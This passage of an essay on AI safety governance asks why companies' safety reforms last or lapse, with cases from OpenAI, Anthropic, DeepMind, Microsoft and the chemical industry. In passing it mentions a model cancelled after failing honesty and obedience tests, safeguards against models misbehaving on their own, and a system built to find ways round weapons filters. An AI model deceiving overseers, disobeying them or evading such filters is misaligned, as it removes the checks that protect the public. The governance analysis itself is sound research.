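Astra is the strongest case because the threshold affected its timing as well as its features. OpenAI delayed the model, limited its hacking abilities, and set it to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that seem risky. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), if the new monitor flagged an action, a ChatGPT user could review it and continue, but the task would stop for a business using Astra through its own software.

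It is less clear that OpenAI followed its policy to the letter. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August the company paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security rules. It could argue that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating, or that announcing the rules counted as specifying the safeguards. Both arguments are plausible, but the second would make the halt very easy to end, because a company can specify a safeguard long before it builds one.

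OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September and released the model broadly two days later. The 2023 framework would also have allowed the release if safeguards had brought the remaining risk down to medium, but OpenAI would have had to say that they had done so. In 2026, it had to say only that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk.

Other restrictions are harder to credit to a published threshold. Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws for as little as $50 a run. But the best-known thresholds in its policy concern weapons and automated research, not hacking, so the company may have acted on its judgement of the danger rather than on a written rule. Anthropic's policy allowed it to release a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, in June 2026, but within days the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend the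 model on national security grounds, as the Future of Life Institute describes. OpenAI based its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra on tests of honesty and obedience, not on one of its framework's danger thresholds.

### Who can tell whether a company complied?

Outsiders can disagree about whether a company followed its safety policy even when both the policy and the model are public. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in hacking ability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its framework required, and therefore of breaking California's AI safety law. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance".

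The dispute was about safeguards against a model that misbehaves on its own, which the framework requires for widespread internal use of any model with High hacking ability. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The framework mentions such independence in its nearby description of the risk, but not in the requirement itself. I find the watchdog's reading more natural, though OpenAI's is not absurd. A company that writes its own rules can benefit from loose wording because it is also the first to interpret the rules.

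*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that outsiders assess whether a company follows its own policy. It notes that Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had already promised to commission such reviews. A reviewer with access to internal records could compare the test results and the safety staff's recommendations with what managers did next. None of the four scoring studies had that access.

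On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which all study AI safety or how models work, would carry out assessments inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for handling disputes and publishing findings. The assessors will examine whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards and monitoring work. This could expose a dangerous model, but it is different from checking whether managers followed the framework when they approved a launch.

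Companies keep some promises without outside pressure. Anthropic planned to build, by January 2027, an internal system that would find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it finished in October 2026, after comparing the system with contests it had run on its biological weapons filters. Anthropic judged the result itself, and the goal did not require it to delay or give up a product.

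## Why do some reforms last while others are dropped?

Most of the reforms that AI companies have dropped were ones they could end without asking anyone. Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause this way, and could have done the same with its plan to test its weapons filters. The reforms that lasted were mostly ones that a court, a legislature or a customer with a contract had a say in ending, or ones that fixed a fault nobody wanted back. A reform can also last without working. The chemical industry has kept one voluntary programme since 1989, but in the programme's early years, members cut their pollution no faster than companies that stayed out.

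### The chemical industry's programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that required members to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices. These specified procedures but set no targets for cutting pollution. Each company graded its own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association expelled nobody for falling short in the programme's first decade.

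In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. US law already required factories to report their toxic emissions, so data existed for both members and non-members. They followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility with others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

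Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved at about the same pace as before, while the rest of the industry sped up. In some calculations, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members. That result disappeared in a stricter test that allowed for lasting differences between companies, but the test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. So the evidence that membership didn't help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Over a longer period, from 1988 to 2001, members' plants did look worse, with toxicity-weighted pollution about 16% higher than if they had matched equivalent plants outside the programme.

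Membership may have protected careless companies. When every company can claim it, outsiders find it harder to tell which ones are careless, and those companies have less reason to improve.

Outside inspection had no clear effect on the programme's results, which suggests that a lack of checking was not the only problem. The association made third-party certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. One possible reason is that the programme's standards were mostly about procedures, so a company could satisfy an inspector just by having those procedures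 in place.

The US nuclear power industry apparently did better. Its own safety institute was backed by a government regulator that could close plants. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King argues that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The later studies of Responsible Care suggest that impartial checks alone are not enough.

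Like nuclear operators, the handful of frontier AI developers can watch one another more easily than 160 chemical companies could. But no regulator is ready to shut down their models. No law requires yearly figures on the harm done by each company's models, as one does for factory emissions, so nobody could repeat King and Lenox's test on AI companies' safety frameworks.

### Promises made under threat

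Some companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that promised to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through if the authorities inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to follow through if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement.

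This is discouraging for reforms that follow a scandal, because a company in trouble often makes its promises under threat, and the trouble may be part of a poor record. It also counts against relying on one dramatic intervention by a regulator instead of regular inspection. The comparison is loose, however, because the factories had promised to obey an existing law, while AI companies often promise things that no law requires.

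Pressure from campaigners can still have lasting effects. Among 300 large American companies between 1993 and 2009, those that faced more boycotts and shareholder proposals were more likely to start publishing a social responsibility report or to put a board committee in charge of social responsibility. Companies that did either were afterwards more willing to accept shareholders' proposals on social issues than similar companies that had done neither. The difference was still there four years later, though part of it arose because the comparison companies became less willing.

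Those reforms made companies easier to influence, but an outside rating of their social responsibility did not rise relative to the comparison group. A new committee at an AI company might similarly give critics a better hearing without changing the product they complained about. It could still help later critics, because someone would have the job of answering them.

### DeepMind Health's reviewers

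DeepMind, the London company that became part of Google DeepMind, set up a health unit in February 2016 and announced a panel of outside reviewers at the same time. Research Professional News later described the panel as a response to concerns about a project with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals. The project produced Streams, an app that did not use AI at the time. Streams shows doctors and nurses test results and warns them of possible kidney injury.

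The panel had unusual freedom. Its nine members signed no confidentiality agreements and could commission experts at DeepMind's expense. The company asked them only to publish a report each year. In July 2017, one day before the first report came out, Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law by giving DeepMind patients' details to test the app.

The reviewers changed the product in small ways. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reported that, after its earlier recommendations, the Streams app gained a warning for users who lost their Wi-Fi or mobile signal and better ways to filter lists of patients. DeepMind also replaced a yes/no button that asked whether a clinician would see a patient, which the panel's experts considered ambiguous, and limited repeated login attempts after a security review that the panel commissioned. A nurse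 might notice these improvements, but none of them stopped or delayed the app, and DeepMind might have made some of them anyway.

The panel also foresaw ways its work could be undone. In June 2018 it asked how far DeepMind Health could resist if Alphabet, Google's parent company, told it to break a promise, and what a new chief executive might change. It recommended finding ways to make public commitments reliable even where they had no legal force. King (2018) replied for the company in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that its contracts with hospitals were binding and that the hospitals controlled the data. This was a fair answer about the contracts, but it did not address public commitments that had no legal force.

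Five months later DeepMind moved the Streams team to Google. Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) said in *Scaling Streams with Google* that hospitals would keep control of patients' data, but did not mention the panel. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, DeepMind confirmed that it would scrap the panel, at least in its existing form, because a body focused on Britain was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business. The regulator said it expected the measures from its audits to remain. The following April, the month Google dissolved its short-lived AI council, Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* relayed reports that panel members had questioned their access to information and the power of their recommendations.

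DeepMind's explanation is partly reasonable because the app was going abroad, but the company could have replaced the panel with an international one. The contracts survived the move because ending them would have required the hospitals' agreement, and a regulator backed the audit measures, but the panel had neither protection.

### Teams that companies closed

Microsoft cut its ethics and society team in March 2023, during a round of 10,000 job losses. The team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. Platformer reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets the rules, but lost some of the people who applied them.

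One of the team's last known projects concerned Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The team warned that the tool could closely imitate living artists and suggested blocking their names. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched it in test countries without blocking the names. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns. If both accounts are right, the team changed the product but did not get the restriction it wanted, much like the reviewers in Ahlawat and colleagues' study.

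OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received that much. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024 when its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, left. In October, as Miles Brundage was also leaving, OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team he led, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI.

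Neither OpenAI team approved releases, and there is no public example of a launch that either one changed, so closing them took away only research and advice. OpenAI kept testing its models, and tests run by other staff later led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. A test that every model must pass is also easier to keep than a team built around two prominent researchers, because the test stays in the release procedure when the researchers resign.

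### From promise to duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes it harder to drop a safety policy quietly. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law to do so.

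The European Union achieves a similar result in a different way. Its code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. A company that leaves the code still has to satisfy the law.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows what such laws add to a voluntary policy. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. The new document covers the risk of less extreme disasters, including a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

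It also covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, so legal requirements brought back a closely related risk, but they have not yet led to much testing for it. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as "exploratory", sets no danger levels for it, and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

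OpenAI can still change the framework. Its legal department oversees revisions, and the company must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. It shows these changes to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which does not clearly give either body a veto. OpenAI will reassess the framework at least once a year. These rules would have required OpenAI to explain the revisions that critics attacked in 2025, but would not have prevented them.

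OpenAI also keeps the decision to release a model. As under the Preparedness Framework, the company judges whether its own safeguards are sufficient, though it must now record why. It "may" consult outside experts. The framework divides hacking ability, for instance, into three tiers but doesn't require a particular safeguard for any of them.

None of these laws requires a government to approve a model before the public can use it. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but only after finding a reason to act. The Illinois audits may show whether a company followed its framework. If auditors check only that the procedures exist, the audits could prove as disappointing as certification in the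 chemical industry.

Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer in California can get into trouble much more easily for breaking its framework than for writing a vague one. The wording can matter a lot, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI and a watchdog read the same safeguard rule differently.

OpenAI has supported more demanding rules. Lehane, who conceded in September that frontier developers "largely set their own rules", endorsed SB 1119, a California bill that would require age checks, parental controls and independent audits for companion chatbots that children use. The bill would make several safeguards that OpenAI had introduced voluntarily legally required. It had passed the legislature and was awaiting the governor's decision.

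### What two attorneys general secured

In October 2025 OpenAI took on a different kind of duty when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the change, which gave them leverage that few outsiders have had over an AI developer.

They used it to protect a reform that already existed, the Safety and Security Committee, which the board had set up after the resignations of 2024. The committee now belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI, and it can still halt a release. The Associated Press reported that its chair, Kolter, would sit on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he could attend the company's board meetings. Directors must also put OpenAI's mission before shareholders' profits on safety and security questions.

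Before this arrangement, OpenAI could have abolished the committee as easily as it closed the Superalignment team. Now doing so would risk a dispute with two states. The arrangement makes the committee harder to abolish, but it can't make the committee use its power. The attorneys general had leverage because they oversee charities and OpenAI started as one. They would not have that leverage over Meta or xAI.

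### Lawsuits and settlements

A settlement can restrict a product more precisely than a policy can, because the other side helps write the terms and can return to court. Clearview AI built a face recognition database from photographs on the internet, and the American Civil Liberties Union sued it under an Illinois privacy law. In a May 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed never to give most private companies and individuals in the United States access to the database, and not to sell to any public body in Illinois, including the police, for five years.

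The company had resisted that outcome, so it probably didn't result from an ethics process or a change of heart. But the settlement covered only the terms the two sides had agreed to, and police outside Illinois could still buy the service.

Facebook's use of face recognition shows how a voluntary reform differs from one required by a settlement. In 2021 Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under the same Illinois law. That November its parent company, Meta, announced that it would shut down the system that recognised people in users' photographs and delete the face data of more than a billion people, citing public concern and uncertain regulation. The lawsuit surely contributed, but the shutdown went beyond what the settlement required, and Meta could return to the technology without anyone's permission. In October 2024 it began testing face recognition again, to catch fraudulent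 advertisements that used celebrities' faces and to help people recover their accounts. These uses are narrower and have a plausible benefit.

Lawsuits can also change a product long before a judgment. Character.AI closed its open-ended chats to children while the cases against it were still pending. Such changes are less secure than a settlement because the company can reverse them once the cases end. But they come sooner, which may matter more for a child using the chatbot now.

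### What keeps a reform in place

Legal force explains the widest range of cases, including why DeepMind's hospital contracts outlasted its panel and why Clearview has not gone back to selling its database to shops. It does not make a reform permanent, since California let its ban on face recognition in police body cameras expire. It also preserves only what the law requires, and the new AI laws mainly require documents and reports. OpenAI's duty to publish a framework will probably outlast most ethics teams, but it affects products less directly than the Clearview settlement does.

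Staff have been better at starting reforms than at keeping them. Google's employees won a ban on weapons work in 2018 but could not stop the company from deleting it seven years later. To keep a reform, staff must be ready to threaten their employer again each time it reconsiders, while a contract stays in force even when nobody is paying attention.

Losing customers makes companies change course quickly. OpenAI rewrote its Pentagon agreement within days. The changes last if customers keep caring and can see whether the company has reversed them. Businesses that buy Windows computers will always want Recall to keep their data safe. People who cancelled ChatGPT over the Pentagon agreement can't see how the military uses the model, so they would struggle to notice if OpenAI loosened the terms.

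Low cost explains why companies adopt some reforms, but not why they keep them. The reviewers at DeepMind Health were unpaid at first, then agreed to an allowance of £6,157 a year each. Nine of them would have cost about £55,000 a year, plus a supplement for the chair and any experts' fees. Google could have afforded that, so cost does not explain why the panel ended. A cheap advisory body is as easy to close as it is to create, and OpenAI has announced nothing that would stop it from dissolving its well-being council. Expense better explains why companies drop promises that could stop a launch, such as Anthropic's promise to pause.

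Some of the most durable product changes have fixed measurable faults. Once Microsoft's software could classify darker-skinned women correctly, the company had no reason to make it worse again. But when a moratorium rests on a technology's errors, as Axon's did, an improvement in measured accuracy is a reason to end it.

The chemical industry's record also suggests that requiring companies to publish measurements does more than having them join a voluntary code. The industry's toxic emissions fell by almost half between 1987 and 1996, when every large factory had to publish its figures, whether or not its owner had joined the industry's code, Responsible Care. New pollution laws probably account for part of the fall. But companies that hadn't joined the code improved at least as fast as those that had.
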